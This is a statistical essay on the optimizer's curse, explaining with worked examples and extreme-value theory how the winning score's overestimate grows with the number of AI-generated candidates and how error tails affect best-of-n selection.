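# How selection error grows with the number of AI-generated candidates

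## Why the option with the best score is overrated

Selection by score means measuring several options and taking the one with the highest score. Employers do it with test results, investors with projected returns, and online shops with experiments that show visitors different versions of a page. The top-scoring option is usually not as good as its score, even when the method of measurement favours no option. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect the optimizer's curse in decision analysis. Statisticians also call it the winner's curse, after the bidder who wins an auction because he overestimated the prize.

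### A product page chosen by its sales

Suppose a firm that sells kettles online asks a language model for forty versions of the product page. It shows each version to a random share of visitors for some weeks and keeps the one with the most sales per hundred visitors. Amazon's *Manage Your Experiments* already does much of this with two versions of a listing. It splits shoppers between them at random, publishes the winner automatically and estimates its effect on sales over one year.

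*Offline-to-Online Creative Optimization with Generative Models and Adaptive Testing* (Lee, Samson and colleagues, 2026) describes a test at Meta of fifty versions of a promotional email, sent to 5.1 million recipients. Human writers wrote ten of the versions, and an AI refined the other forty. The best AI version's open rate was 45.1 per cent higher than the best human version's. New versions cost very little to write, but traffic for testing them was scarce.

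Some notation makes the problem exact. There are n candidates. Each has a true value V, which for the kettle firm is the profit that the page would bring in the long run, put on the same scale as the sales count. Each also has a score S, the number that the test produces. The error X is the difference, so

S = V + X.

The winner, w, is the candidate with the highest score. The overestimate is the winner's expected score minus its expected true value, E[S_w] − E[V_w], which equals its expected error E[X_w]. (E stands for the average over many repetitions.)

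Now suppose that the test is unbiased for every page, so that page 17's average score over many runs equals its true value. The winner may be page 17 in one run and page 4 in the next, and a page is more likely to win in a run where its error is positive. The winning scores are therefore higher, on average, than the true values of the pages that won.

Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof. Let b be the candidate with the highest true value. Then

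S_w − V_w ≥ S_w − V_b ≥ S_b − V_b.

The left inequality holds because no candidate has a higher true value than b, and the right one holds because no candidate has a higher score than w. Since b is the same candidate in every run, its error averages zero, so the winner's error averages zero or more. The winner's error averages exactly zero only if b has the top score every time. This result holds whatever the shape of the error distribution.

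### Three options worth nothing

Smith and Winkler give an example with three options, each with a true value of zero. The estimates are independent and normally distributed, with mean zero and standard deviation one. The highest of the three estimates has a mean of 3/(2√π), or about 0.85. Because the chosen option is worth zero, the expected overestimate is also about 0.85. The highest estimate falls below zero only when all three do, which happens one time in eight.

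If three product pages for a kettle all truly sell 5 kettles per hundred visitors, and the test has an error with a standard deviation of 0.4, the winning page will appear to sell 5.34 on average. A firm that orders stock based on that figure will have about a third of a kettle too many for every hundred visitors. The overestimate grows with the number of candidates.

Equal options are an extreme case, because even perfect measurement could not tell them apart. Smith and Winkler also considered true values of −Δ, 0 and Δ, with the same errors as before. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) replaced the overestimates printed in 2006, which were wrong because of a simulation fault. The old numbers still appear in Ben-Haim's notes and elsewhere. The table below shows the corrected figures for the overestimate and the chance of picking the best option, and its last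 two columns follow from the same normal model.

| Separation Δ | Expected overestimate | Chance of picking the best option | Winner's expected true value | Expected shortfall against the best option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 0.33 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.4 | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.13 | 0.27 |
| 1.0 | 0.54 | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| 2.0 | 0.21 | 0.92 | 1.84 | 0.16 |
| 3.0 | 0.07 | 0.98 | 2.95 | 0.05 |

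The overestimate shrinks slowly as the gaps between the options' true values grow. When neighbouring options differ by one standard deviation of the error, the overestimate is still nearly two thirds as large as it is for identical options.

### Overestimate, true value and shortfall

It is easy to run together the overestimate, the winner's true value, and the shortfall, meaning the true value that the chooser gives up by not having picked the best candidate in the pool. Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, separate the overestimate from the shortfall (they call the latter regret) and connect them by an identity:

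overestimate − shortfall = winner's score − true value of the best candidate.

At a separation of one, the left side is 0.54 − 0.32, or 0.22. The 2006 paper mistakenly printed this figure as the expected disappointment at that separation, and the rest of the old column fits the same pattern. The faulty simulation probably subtracted the best option's true value instead of the chosen option's.

The shortfall and the overestimate do not rise and fall together. When the options are identical, the overestimate is largest but the shortfall is zero, because there is no better option to miss. As the separation between options grows, the shortfall rises to about a third of a standard deviation, at separations a little under one, then falls as mistakes become rare.

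The option with the best score can be an excellent choice even when its score is far too high. At a separation of one, the top scorer's true value averages 0.68, compared with zero for a blind pick, but its score averages 1.22. The score is therefore useful for choosing an option but badly overstates its value. *The optimizer's curse*, a 2026 post on a Columbia University statistics blog, makes the same point about decision trees, where the decisions may be perfectly good even though the estimates of their results are too optimistic. The overestimate matters little when the kettle firm decides which page to publish, but it matters a great deal when the firm decides how many kettles to order or whether a new page justifies the cost of switching.

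### Measurement noise and metric bias

Each page's error X is the sum of measurement noise and metric bias. Measurement noise is the part that changes when the firm repeats its test with new visitors. Metric bias is the lasting difference between what the test counts, which is sales, and what the firm wants, which is profit. For example, a page that exaggerates how fast the kettle boils may sell more kettles in every test but also lead to more returns.

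More data reduces the noise, whose standard deviation falls with the square root of the number of visitors. In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) show how much the winning score can overstate performance when AI-written candidates compete on small tests. They had language models rewrite their own instructions, four new versions at a time, and kept the best version whenever it beat the current one on a fixed set of tasks. With 16 tasks, the final version's score exceeded its accuracy on 600 separate tasks by 13 to 20 percentage points. With 256 tasks, the gap was 1 to 5 points. These gaps accumulated over many choices made on the same tasks, so a single choice among four might produce a smaller one.

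Noise was a much smaller problem in Meta's email test. If its three batches were equal in size, each version reached about 34,000 people in the first one. At an assumed open rate of 20 per cent, the standard error would be about one per cent of that rate, so noise can explain very little of a 45 per cent lead. Metric bias is still possible, because Lee and colleagues counted opens and did not report purchases, and a subject line can be very good at getting an email opened without selling anything.

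Selection favours metric bias much as it favours noise. If some pages exaggerate more than others, the top seller will tend to be one that exaggerates more than most, and a second test will not expose it because its sales will hold up. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, show how far this can go using an artificial version of a real problem, placing refugees in cities. They built the data so that no placement rule could raise employment above the level achieved by random placement. A common method, which fits a predictive model to past placements and uses its predictions both to choose a rule and to evaluate it, still produced estimated gains of around 60 per cent. Choosing with one half of the data and evaluating with the other deals with noise, but not reliably with systematic error, since models fitted to both halves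 can make the same mistake. A randomised test of whole pages is safer because a plain average of sales is an unbiased measure of sales. Retesting on fresh visitors then removes the noise, but the difference between sales and profit remains.

Metric bias varies in size, and some metrics are good. *PROXIMA* (2026) cites a Netflix evaluation of 1,098 test arms in which predictions from 14 days of data were 95 per cent consistent with outcomes at 63 days. Precision for launch decisions was lower, at 79 per cent, so the 63-day outcomes did not support about one in five of the launches that the predictions favoured. Such checks can mislead because a firm normally measures the metric and the goal on the same customers, so the chance errors in the two move together and can look like real agreement. In *The Noise Is the Signal*, Provenzano (2026) examines this problem with 262 experiments and avoids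 it by measuring the metric and the goal on separate random halves of the customers.

### Light and heavy tails

The error in the winning option's score depends on how often the scoring makes extreme errors. The tail of the error distribution describes this frequency as P(X > x), the probability that an error X exceeds some high level x.

An error is light-tailed if extreme values become rare at least exponentially fast. For some positive constants C and t,

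P(X > x) ≤ C e^(−tx) for every x ≥ 0.

It is heavy-tailed if extreme values become rare more slowly than any exponential. For every t > 0, however small,

P(X > x) > e^(−tx) once x is large enough.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) also write the score as true value plus error in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, and they define heavy tails by an equivalent limit.

The normal distribution is light-tailed. A normal error exceeds three standard deviations about once in 740 draws and six standard deviations about once in a billion. The standard heavy-tailed example is a power law, where P(X > x) shrinks like x^(-a). The exponent a is called the tail index, and a smaller a means a heavier tail. With a = 3, an error above 2x is one-eighth as likely as an error above x, however far out in the tail x is.

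Kwa and colleagues note that when the sum of two independent heavy-tailed quantities of the same kind is very large, it is most likely because one of them is extreme and the other is ordinary. A score is the sum of true value and error, so it matters a good deal for selection which of the two has the heavier tail.

In the kettle test, the noise is probably light-tailed, because averages over many visitors tend towards the normal distribution. This reasoning does not apply to metric bias. Nearly all the pages might have small biases while one in ten thousand triggers a fault that records every order a hundred times. Real scores have limits, and a bounded error cannot strictly be heavy-tailed, but Kwa and colleagues treat it as effectively heavy-tailed if it can grow large enough and a heavy-tailed distribution fits it well over its range.

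### The baseline: independent candidates from one source

In the baseline model, each of the n candidates has a true value and an error, drawn as a pair from the same distribution and independently of the other candidates' pairs. *Whether or Where?* (2026) applies this model to AI outputs. A model answers the same prompt N times, a score picks one answer, and the analysis tracks that answer's true value separately. The three worthless options are the special case in which true value does not vary. The baseline leaves open whether V and X are related within a single candidate.

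Real candidates often share some of their error. Error that all candidates share cannot change their ranking, and if it averages zero, it adds nothing to the average overestimate of the winner's score. Smith and Winkler illustrate this with two equally good options whose estimates are each as likely to be too high as too low, always by the same fixed amount. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high three times in four, and the winner's score is too high by half that amount on average. If the errors always agree, the average overestimate is zero. AI-written candidates fall somewhere between, because they are often rewrites of one text and are scored with the same test. In Hu and Tang's experiments, roughly half of the error variance in the measured gains was common to all candidates in a round.

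Drawing from one source also means that no candidate is known in advance to have a noisier score than the rest. When some scores are known to be noisier, the candidate with the top score can be the wrong pick. A reader's comment on lukeprog's essay *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* gives an example. Nine boxes hold 45 gold coins each, but their labels can be off by up to 20 either way, and the highest of the nine labels reads 60. A tenth box has an almost exact label of 50. Someone who knows how reliable the labels are should take the tenth box.

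## How fast the overestimate grows with the number of candidates

The growth is easiest to work out when all the candidates are equally good. The winner is then the candidate with the largest error, so the overestimate is the expected maximum of n errors. Ben-Haim's notes list this maximum for up to ten candidates with independent normal errors. It is 0.56 standard deviations of the error with two candidates, 1.03 with four and 1.54 with ten. Going from two candidates to four therefore adds 0.47 standard deviations, almost as much as the 0.51 added by going from four to ten.

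For any number of candidates, let F(x) be the probability that a single error is at most x, and let f(x) be its density. The largest of n independent errors is at most x only if all of them are, which has probability F(x)^n. The maximum therefore has density n f(x) F(x)^(n−1), and its expected value is

E[max] = ∫ x · n f(x) F(x)^(n−1) dx.

This integral is easy for a computer but does not show how the result depends on n. A rule of thumb does.

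### The 1/n rule

Among n candidates, the expected number with an error above x is n P(X > x). If x is low, many candidates exceed it, and if x is very high, almost certainly none does. The largest error should lie near the level where the expected number is one. Pruszczyk and Schehr (2026), in *Extreme value statistics and some applications in statistical physics*, define the typical value of the maximum, μ_n, in this way:

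n P(X > μ_n) = 1, or P(X > μ_n) = 1/n.

With a hundred candidates, the largest error is near the level that one error in a hundred exceeds. That level is a typical size for the largest error, not its exact average. For n candidates, let μ_n be the level that each error has a 1/n chance of exceeding. The chance that at least one of n independent errors exceeds μ_n is 1 − (1 − 1/n)^n, which is 65 per cent for ten candidates and approaches 63 per cent as n grows.

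The same reasoning applies to scores. *Whether or Where?* points out that with 64 candidates, the winner comes from the top one per cent of the score distribution about half the time. A flaw that affects only one candidate in ten thousand, such as the fault that inflates a page's recorded orders, rarely affects a small search. A firm testing forty pages has a 0.4 per cent chance of including such a page, compared with 63 per cent for a firm testing ten thousand. If the faulty page is included, it will probably win.

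### Growth for each kind of tail

Solving P(X > μ_n) = 1/n for a particular error distribution shows how fast the largest error grows.

If errors are bounded, the overestimate cannot grow past the bound. For errors spread evenly between 0 and 1, the rule gives μ_n = 1 − 1/n. The exact expected maximum is n/(n + 1), so a tenfold increase in candidates closes about nine tenths of the remaining gap to 1.

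For exponential errors, P(X > x) = e^(−x), so μ_n = ln n, and each doubling of the number of candidates adds ln 2, or about 0.69. The exact expected maximum is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n, which is close to ln n + 0.577 when n is large. The sum can be explained with n light bulbs that have exponential lifetimes averaging one year, so an old bulb is no more likely to fail tomorrow than a new one. The first failure comes after 1/n of a year on average, the next after a further 1/(n − 1), and so on until the last bulb, which lasts another year on average. These waits add up to the expected lifetime of the longest-lasting bulb.

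The tail of a standard normal error falls roughly like e^(−x²/2). Setting this equal to 1/n gives

μ_n ≈ √(2 ln n),

multiplied by the standard deviation if that is not one. Here each doubling adds less than the one before.

For a power law with P(X > x) = x^(−a) for x ≥ 1, the rule gives μ_n = n^(1/a). The expected maximum is larger than this typical value, because the very largest errors pull the average up. For large n it is

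E[max] ≈ n^(1/a) Γ(1 − 1/a), for a > 1.

Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to non-whole numbers. The factor is 1.35 for a = 3 and 1.77 for a = 2, and it grows without limit as a approaches 1. When a is 1 or less, even a single error has an infinite expected value, so the expected overestimate is infinite too. The typical maximum is still finite. For the Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve with tail index 1, Pruszczyk and Schehr find that it is about n/π, so doubling the number of candidates doubles the typical largest error.

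If P(X > x) falls like e^(−x^θ) for some positive θ, the largest error grows like (ln n)^(1/θ). A θ of 2 gives the normal distribution's rate, a θ of 1 gives the exponential's, and a θ below 1 gives a heavy tail that is heavier than the exponential but lighter than any power law. Going from 100 candidates to 10,000 doubles ln n, which multiplies (ln n)^(1/θ) by about 1.4 when θ is 2, by 2 when θ is 1, and by 4 when θ is one half. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) derives a limit of this order on the score reached by best-of-n, which draws n outputs from a model and keeps the one with the highest score.

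### The expected maximum from ten to a million candidates

The table below shows the overestimate for equally good candidates under four error distributions, in standard deviations of the error. Each distribution is shifted and scaled to have mean zero and standard deviation one. The last column shows the square-root approximation to the normal values.

| Candidates (n) | Uniform (bounded) | Normal | Exponential | Power law, a = 3 | √(2 ln n) |
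|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.42 | 1.54 | 1.93 | 1.67 | 2.15 |
| 100 | 1.70 | 2.51 | 4.19 | 5.53 | 3.03 |
| 1,000 | 1.73 | 3.24 | 6.49 | 13.91 | 3.72 |
| 10,000 | 1.73 | 3.85 | 8.79 | 31.96 | 4.29 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.73 | 4.86 | 13.39 | 154.63 | 5.26 |

The first two normal values also follow from *Calculating the expected range of normal samples* (2026), which gives the average distance between the highest and lowest of n normal draws. By symmetry, this distance is twice the expected maximum. Each power-law value is the exact mean of the largest draw, n! Γ(2/3)/Γ(n + 2/3), minus the distribution's mean of 1.5, with the difference divided by the standard deviation of 0.87.

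With ten candidates, the four distributions give similar results, and the exponential gives a larger overestimate than the power law. The power law overtakes it at about two dozen candidates. With 10,000 candidates, the power-law overestimate is eight times that of the normal distribution. A firm that has only compared ten pages at a time therefore has little evidence about how large the overestimate would be in a search over thousands, even if it has measured its past overestimates carefully.

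From 100 to 10,000 candidates, the normal maximum rises by about half, from 2.51 to 3.85. The expected maximum of the original power law, before any shifting or stretching, rises from 6.3 to 29.2, which is more than fourfold. (The shifted column rises even more steeply, because subtracting the mean takes away a larger share of the smaller figure.)

The square-root formula overshoots the exact normal values at every n in the table, by 39 per cent at ten candidates and 8 per cent at a million. The reason is that the normal tail is thinner than e^(−x²/2). At high x it is closer to e^(−x²/2) divided by x√(2π), and the shortcut ignores the divisor. *On the cover time of the emerging giant* (2018), a paper about random walks on networks, gives the next term:

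E[max] ≈ √(2 ln n) − (ln ln n + ln 4π − 2γ) / √(8 ln n),

where γ is Euler's constant, about 0.577. At n = 100 this gives 2.56, against an exact value of 2.51. Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues (2024) offer a simpler approximation for anything from two candidates to a hundred million, (0.2069 ln(ln n) + 0.942)^4. It is within about 0.01 of every normal value in the table. At a hundred million candidates it gives 5.7, so a normal error remains modest even in an enormous search.

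The square-root formula is still an upper limit. The same paper on random walks notes that for normal errors with mean zero and standard deviations of at most σ, the expected maximum never exceeds σ√(2 ln n), whether or not the errors are correlated.

### Three limiting types

The particular formulas above belong to a general result, the Fisher–Tippett–Gnedenko theorem. Let M_n be the largest of n independent errors from one distribution. Suppose that, for some choice of shifts d_n and positive scales c_n, the distribution of

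(M_n − d_n) / c_n

settles down as n grows to a limit that is not a single fixed value. The limit must then have one of three forms, apart from a change of location and scale.

| Type | Limiting probability of a value at most x | Error distributions that lead to it |
|---|---|---|
| Gumbel | exp(−e^(−x)) | normal, exponential, gamma, log-normal |
| Fréchet | exp(−x^(−a)) for x > 0 | power laws with tail index a |
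| Weibull | exp(−\|x\|^k) for x < 0, with k > 0 | many bounded distributions, such as the uniform |

Pruszczyk and Schehr compare the theorem to the central limit theorem, a similar result for averages. For exponential errors, the probability that all n are below ln n + z is (1 − e^(−z)/n)^n, which tends to the Gumbel form exp(−e^(−z)) as n grows. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, use the theorem to study AI answers. Because best-of-n depends only on the highest score, three types cover most scoring distributions.

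The theorem does not guarantee that a limit exists. Counts with a Poisson distribution, for example, have none, because their maximum keeps jumping between whole numbers. Even when the distribution of the maximum converges, its mean may not. Proving that the mean converges requires a further theorem, which James Pickands published in 1968 and which *Alpha-divergence Variational Inference Meets Importance Weighted Auto-Encoders* (2022) applies to the normal maximum. The constants in the growth formulas come from this convergence of the mean, since 0.577 is the mean of the Gumbel limit and Γ(1 − 1/a) is the mean of the Fréchet limit.

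Some heavy-tailed distributions have the Gumbel type rather than the Fréchet type. *Extreme fluctuations in noisy task-completion landscapes on scale-free networks* lists the log-normal distribution, whose logarithm is normal, under Gumbel, although its tail is heavy. By the 1/n rule, the largest of 100 standard log-normal errors is typically about 10, and the largest of 10,000 is about 41. This fourfold rise is nearly as steep as that of the power law with a = 3. A Gumbel limit therefore does not guarantee slow growth, and the tail matters more for selection than the type.

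### How much the winning error varies

The expected maximum is an average over many searches. The maximum from a single search may be quite different, by an amount that again depends on the tail.

With normal errors, the maximum becomes more predictable as n grows, because its variance falls roughly like π²/(12 ln n). Biau (2026), in *The Random Analyst*, considers an analyst who tries 2,981 ways of estimating a quantity whose true value is zero. The estimates are independent and unbiased, each with a standard error of 0.100, and the analyst reports the highest. The reported value averages 0.354 (the square-root formula would give 0.400), with a standard deviation of only 0.033. A second analyst who repeats the whole search with new data will probably report a similar number, although the chance that both choose the same method is 1 in 2,981. Close agreement between two such searches doesn't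 confirm the result, because both overestimate by similar amounts.

The spread of the largest error settles at about 1.3 standard deviations of a single error when errors are exponential, but grows in proportion to the largest error when they follow a power law. When a = 3 and n is large, the median of the largest error is about 17 per cent below its mean, but about one search in twenty produces an error at least twice that mean. A firm with errors like these could see moderate overestimates in most of its searches and then a huge one. Until then, the average overestimate in its record would be lower than the true average.

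### When true values vary

Real candidates are not all equally good. Suppose that V and X are independent and normal, with the errors averaging zero. The score S = V + X is then normal too, with variance Var(V) + Var(X). Let m(n) be the expected maximum of n standard normal draws, as in the table's normal column. The winner's score is above the average score by an expected

√(Var(V) + Var(X)) · m(n).

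Part of this lead is error and part is true value. For normal variables, the expected error of a candidate is a fixed share of its score's distance from the average, and that share is Var(X)/(Var(V) + Var(X)). Multiplying the two gives

overestimate = Var(X) / √(Var(V) + Var(X)) · m(n).

Biau derives the same result differently, using a model in which the analyst selects on one quantity and reports another. The expected error in the reported quantity is the error's standard deviation, times m(n), times the correlation between the selection score and the error. Here, that correlation is the standard deviation of X divided by the standard deviation of S.

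For the kettle firm's forty pages, the test error has a standard deviation of 0.4 kettles per hundred visitors, and m(40) is 2.16. If every page truly sells 5 kettles per hundred visitors, the winner's expected score is 5.86, compared with 5.34 when there were only three pages. If the pages' true sales instead vary around an average of 5 with a standard deviation of 0.3, the standard deviation of the scores rises to 0.5 and the winner's expected score to 6.08. Of that 1.08 lead over the average, 0.39 is real, so the overestimate falls from 0.86 to 0.69.

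Variation in true value makes the overestimate smaller but does not change how it grows with n, since m(n) multiplies the whole expression. With three options separated by fixed gaps, by contrast, wide gaps almost remove the overestimate. A large pool of random draws usually contains several good candidates close together near the top, and error determines which one is selected.

Reducing the measurement error shrinks the overestimate by a larger proportion than the error itself. If the firm shows each page to four times as many visitors, the standard deviation of the error halves to 0.2, and the overestimate falls from 0.69 to 0.24. It falls by more than half because the errors are half as large and also have less influence on which page wins.

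### When candidates share part of their error

The formulas so far assume independent errors. The simplest departure is a set of normal errors in which every pair has the same correlation r, between 0 and 1. Biau writes each error as a shared part plus a separate part. With an error standard deviation of σ,

X_i = σ (√r Z_0 + √(1 − r) Z_i),

where Z_0 is common to all the candidates, Z_i belongs to candidate i alone, and all of them are independent standard normal draws. The shared part averages zero and leaves the ranking alone, so the expected maximum is

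√(1 − r) · σ · m(n).

A correlation of 0.5, roughly the level in Hu and Tang's experiments, shrinks the maximum by 29 per cent. For a hundred equally good candidates, the overestimate falls from 2.51 standard deviations to 1.77, about the same as for sixteen independent candidates. A correlation of 0.9 shrinks the maximum by 68 per cent.

If true values also vary, the earlier formula still works if (1 − r) Var(X) replaces Var(X). When r is one half, the kettle firm's overestimate with forty varied pages falls from 0.69 to 0.42.

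The winning score still contains the full shared error, so the smaller average overestimate does not make that score more trustworthy in any one test. In the kettle example with r = 0.5, the shared error has a standard deviation of 0.28 kettles per hundred visitors and can raise or lower the scores of all forty pages together. It cancels when the firm subtracts one page's sales from another's, so a firm that estimates its measurement error from how much equally good pages differ will measure only the separate part.

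The shared part also need not average zero. If the firm always runs its tests in the weeks before Christmas, every page will sell at a higher rate than it would over a full year, and all of that seasonal gain adds to the overestimate. To detect it, the firm needs information from outside the test, such as known full-year sales for one of the tested pages.

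## With light-tailed errors, more candidates still improve the choice

The overestimate grows with the number of candidates, but the choice can still improve because a larger pool contains better candidates. How much it improves depends on how heavy the tail of the error distribution is.

Suppose again that V and X are independent and normal, with errors averaging zero. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the expected true value of a candidate with score s:

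E[V | S = s] = E[V] + (s − E[V]) · Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(X)).

A candidate's expected lead over the average in true value is therefore a fixed share of its lead in score. The winner's lead in score averages √(Var(V) + Var(X)) · m(n), where m(n) is the expected maximum of n standard normal draws. Multiplying the two gives

E[V_w] − E[V] = Var(V) / √(Var(V) + Var(X)) · m(n).

This is the formula for the overestimate with Var(V) in place of Var(X) in the numerator. The real gain and the overestimate are both multiples of m(n), so their ratio is the same at every n. For the kettle firm's varied pages, the real gain is 56 per cent of the overestimate. Going from forty pages to ten thousand raises the real gain from 0.39 to 0.69 kettles per hundred visitors, and the overestimate from 0.69 to 1.23.

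If true values and errors have the same variance, the gain and the overestimate are equal. All figures in the table are relative to the average candidate, in standard deviations of true value.

| Candidates (n) | Winner's expected score | Winner's expected true value | Overestimate | Expected true value of the best candidate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.09 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 1.77 | 2.51 |
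| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 2.29 | 3.24 |
| 10,000 | 5.45 | 2.72 | 2.72 | 3.85 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.88 | 3.44 | 3.44 | 4.86 |

Going from 100 candidates to 10,000 raises both the error in the chosen candidate's estimate and its true quality by 0.95. Each additional candidate helps less, though: the first 100 improve the choice by 1.77, the next 9,900 by 0.95, and the 990,000 after that by 0.72. The gap between the chosen candidate and the best one in the pool also grows, from about 0.7 with 100 candidates to 1.1 with 10,000, because the best candidate's quality rises faster than the chosen one's.

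Adding candidates also makes the winner less likely to be worse than average. With equal variances, the chance that a candidate with a given score is worse than average equals the chance that a new candidate would outscore it. A new candidate outscores the best of n earlier ones with probability 1/(n + 1), so the winner is worse than average with the same probability, which is about one per cent for a hundred candidates.

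*Sublinear Maximum Inner Product Search using Concomitants of Extreme Order Statistics* (2020), a paper on searching large databases, gives a more general result from the statisticians David and Galambos. For any jointly normal V and S, the winner's expected lead in true value is the correlation between V and S, times the standard deviation of V, times m(n). By the same result, when true value and error have equal variances, the standard deviation of the winner's true value falls from 1 for a random pick to 0.77 at a hundred candidates, and it never falls below 0.71. The winner's true value therefore remains uncertain even in a very large search, where the winning score is predictable.

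### The average true value at each score rank

The normal formula says nothing about other distributions. *Whether or Where?* uses an identity that holds for any continuous distribution of scores. Let u be the fraction of all possible candidates that score below a given candidate, so that u = 0.99 marks the start of the top one per cent. Let Q(u) be the average true value of candidates at that rank. Then

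E[V_w] = ∫₀¹ Q(u) · n u^(n−1) du.

The rank of a randomly drawn candidate is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. A candidate at rank u wins if the other n − 1 candidates all score lower, which has probability u^(n−1). Any of the n candidates could be the winner, so the probability density of the winner's rank is n·u^(n−1). Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues had earlier used the same set-up to analyse best-of-n in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025).

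The winner's expected true value is thus a weighted average of Q. With one candidate, every rank has the same weight. With 100 candidates, the weight is 100 at the top, 0.6 at the 95th percentile and 0.003 at the 90th. Replacing every score by its logarithm would not change the average, because only the order of the scores matters.

OpenAI describes best-of-n as roughly equivalent to taking the top 1/n of the distribution. For large n, the winner comes from the top 5/n of scores about 99 per cent of the time. As n grows, the winner therefore almost always comes from an ever narrower band of top scores, and the distribution below that band stops affecting the choice.

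A small search, by contrast, rarely reaches the very highest scores. *Whether or Where?* proves that if two scoring methods have the same Q except in the top fraction δ of scores, their results with n candidates differ by at most 1 − (1 − δ)^n of the full range of true values.

### When an extra candidate lowers the result

Subtracting the identity for n candidates from the identity for n + 1 gives the expected effect of one more candidate:

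∫₀¹ uⁿ (1 − u) dQ(u).

The new candidate changes the outcome only if it outscores the current leader. The winner's rank then rises from the old leader's to the new one's, and the expected true value changes by the difference in Q between those two ranks. A given rank u lies between them if all n earlier candidates fall below u, with probability uⁿ, and the new one lands above it, with probability 1 − u. The probability of both is uⁿ(1 − u), which is largest at u = n/(n + 1), close to the top.

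If Q never falls as u rises, adding candidates cannot lower the expected result. For the expected result to keep falling at all large n, Q must fall at the highest values of u. A dip at lower values may not cause a decline, because a rise on either side can outweigh it.

The best-of-n curve can turn more than once even when true value is bounded, contrary to Khalaf and colleagues' claim that for any bounded true value it either moves in one direction or turns exactly once. Suppose the bottom half of the scores belong to candidates worth 0, the next 40 per cent to candidates worth 0.8, the next 9 per cent to candidates worth 0.3, and the top one per cent to candidates worth 0.9. The winner's expected true value rises from 0.36 with one candidate to 0.60 with four, falls to 0.47 with 23, and then rises towards 0.90. A firm that stopped adding candidates at the first decline would miss a third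 of the attainable value.

*Whether or Where?* proves that the curve has no more turns than Q does, so stopping at the first decline is safe if Q has a single peak. Averages over many tasks may have more than one, because easy tasks can peak early and hard ones late.

### Three kinds of error tail

The shape of Q near the top depends on the error. *Whether or Where?* works this out for true values that lie within a fixed range and errors that are independent of them. The result depends on one number, λ, the rate at which the logarithm of the error density f falls far out in the tail:

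λ = limit of −(d/dx) ln f(x) as x grows.

For a normal error with standard deviation σ, this rate is x/σ², which grows without limit as x increases. For an exponential tail, the rate is constant. For a power law with tail index a, it is (a + 1)/x, which shrinks to zero as x increases.

| Error tail | λ | Examples | Winner's expected true value as n grows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lighter than exponential | infinite | normal | approaches the highest possible value |
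| Exponential type | positive and finite | exponential, Laplace, logistic | approaches a plateau above the average but below the highest value |
| Heavy | zero | Student's t, power law, log-normal | returns to the average |

To see where the rows come from, suppose that half the candidates are worth 1 and half are worth 0. A candidate with a score of s is either good, with an error of s − 1, or bad, with an error of s. The odds that it is good are f(s − 1)/f(s), where f is the probability density of the errors, so they depend on how much less likely the larger error is.

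With normal errors of standard deviation one, the odds that a candidate with score s is good are e^(s − 1/2). A candidate that scores 2 has an 82 per cent chance of being good, and the chance rises to 97 per cent at a score of 4 and 99.6 per cent at a score of 6. Each extra point makes it less likely that the candidate is bad, so Q rises to 1.

A Laplace distribution has two exponential tails placed back to back. If its standard deviation is also one, the odds that a candidate is good are e^1.41, or about 4.1 to 1, at any score above 1. A candidate therefore has an 80 per cent chance of being good whether it scores 2 or 20. The reason is the same as for the light bulbs, whose age doesn't help predict their remaining life. Above 1, both good and bad candidates need a positive error to reach the score, and a higher score becomes less likely by the same factor for both.

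With a power law, the odds approach 1 as s grows, so an extreme score eventually says nothing about quality.

### How quickly the limits arrive

With normal errors, the choice approaches the best possible result very slowly as candidates are added. In the example above, the winner is good about 94 per cent of the time with a hundred candidates and 98 per cent with ten thousand. If the chooser could recognise a good candidate with certainty, it would succeed 99.9 per cent of the time with ten candidates.

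Yano and colleagues study this contrast for AI answers that are either right or wrong. With a perfect selector, the failure rate falls exponentially in n, because selection fails only if every answer is wrong. If right and wrong answers instead have normally distributed scores with the same standard deviation σ, and the right ones score higher on average, accuracy still tends to 100 per cent, but far more slowly. For a gap of 1 between the average scores, *Whether or Where?* finds that the failure rate falls roughly like e^(−√(2 ln n)/σ), which is slower than any fixed power of 1/n.

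If true values are spread continuously up to a maximum, the choice improves even more slowly as candidates are added. For true values spread evenly between 0 and 1, the chosen candidate's true value falls short of the maximum by about σ/√(2 ln n) when n is large. Halving that gap requires raising n to the fourth power, for example from a hundred candidates to a hundred million.

In the exponential case, by contrast, the result plateaus quickly. In the Laplace example, twenty candidates bring it within 0.001 of its limit. Adding more would cost money and inflate the winning score while barely improving the choice.

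The height of the plateau is

E[V e^(λV)] / E[e^(λV)],

which is an average of the true values in which each value v has the extra weight e^(λv). Small errors mean a large λ, which puts nearly all the weight on the best candidates. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, calculate the plateau for true values spread evenly between 0 and 1 and exponential errors. If the errors average 0.1, the plateau is at 0.90 and begins at the top tenth of scores. If they average 1, it is at only 0.58, barely better than the 0.50 of a random pick, and it covers the top 63 per cent of scores.

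### Light tails do not rule out a temporary fall

The table describes the limit, and a search of realistic size may behave quite differently. *Whether or Where?* gives the exact condition under which adding candidates never lowers the winner's expected true value, whatever the distribution of true values. The logarithm of the error density must be concave, meaning that its graph never bends upwards. Normal, exponential, Laplace and logistic errors all satisfy this. For every other error density, some population of good and bad candidates makes Q fall at some point as candidates are added.

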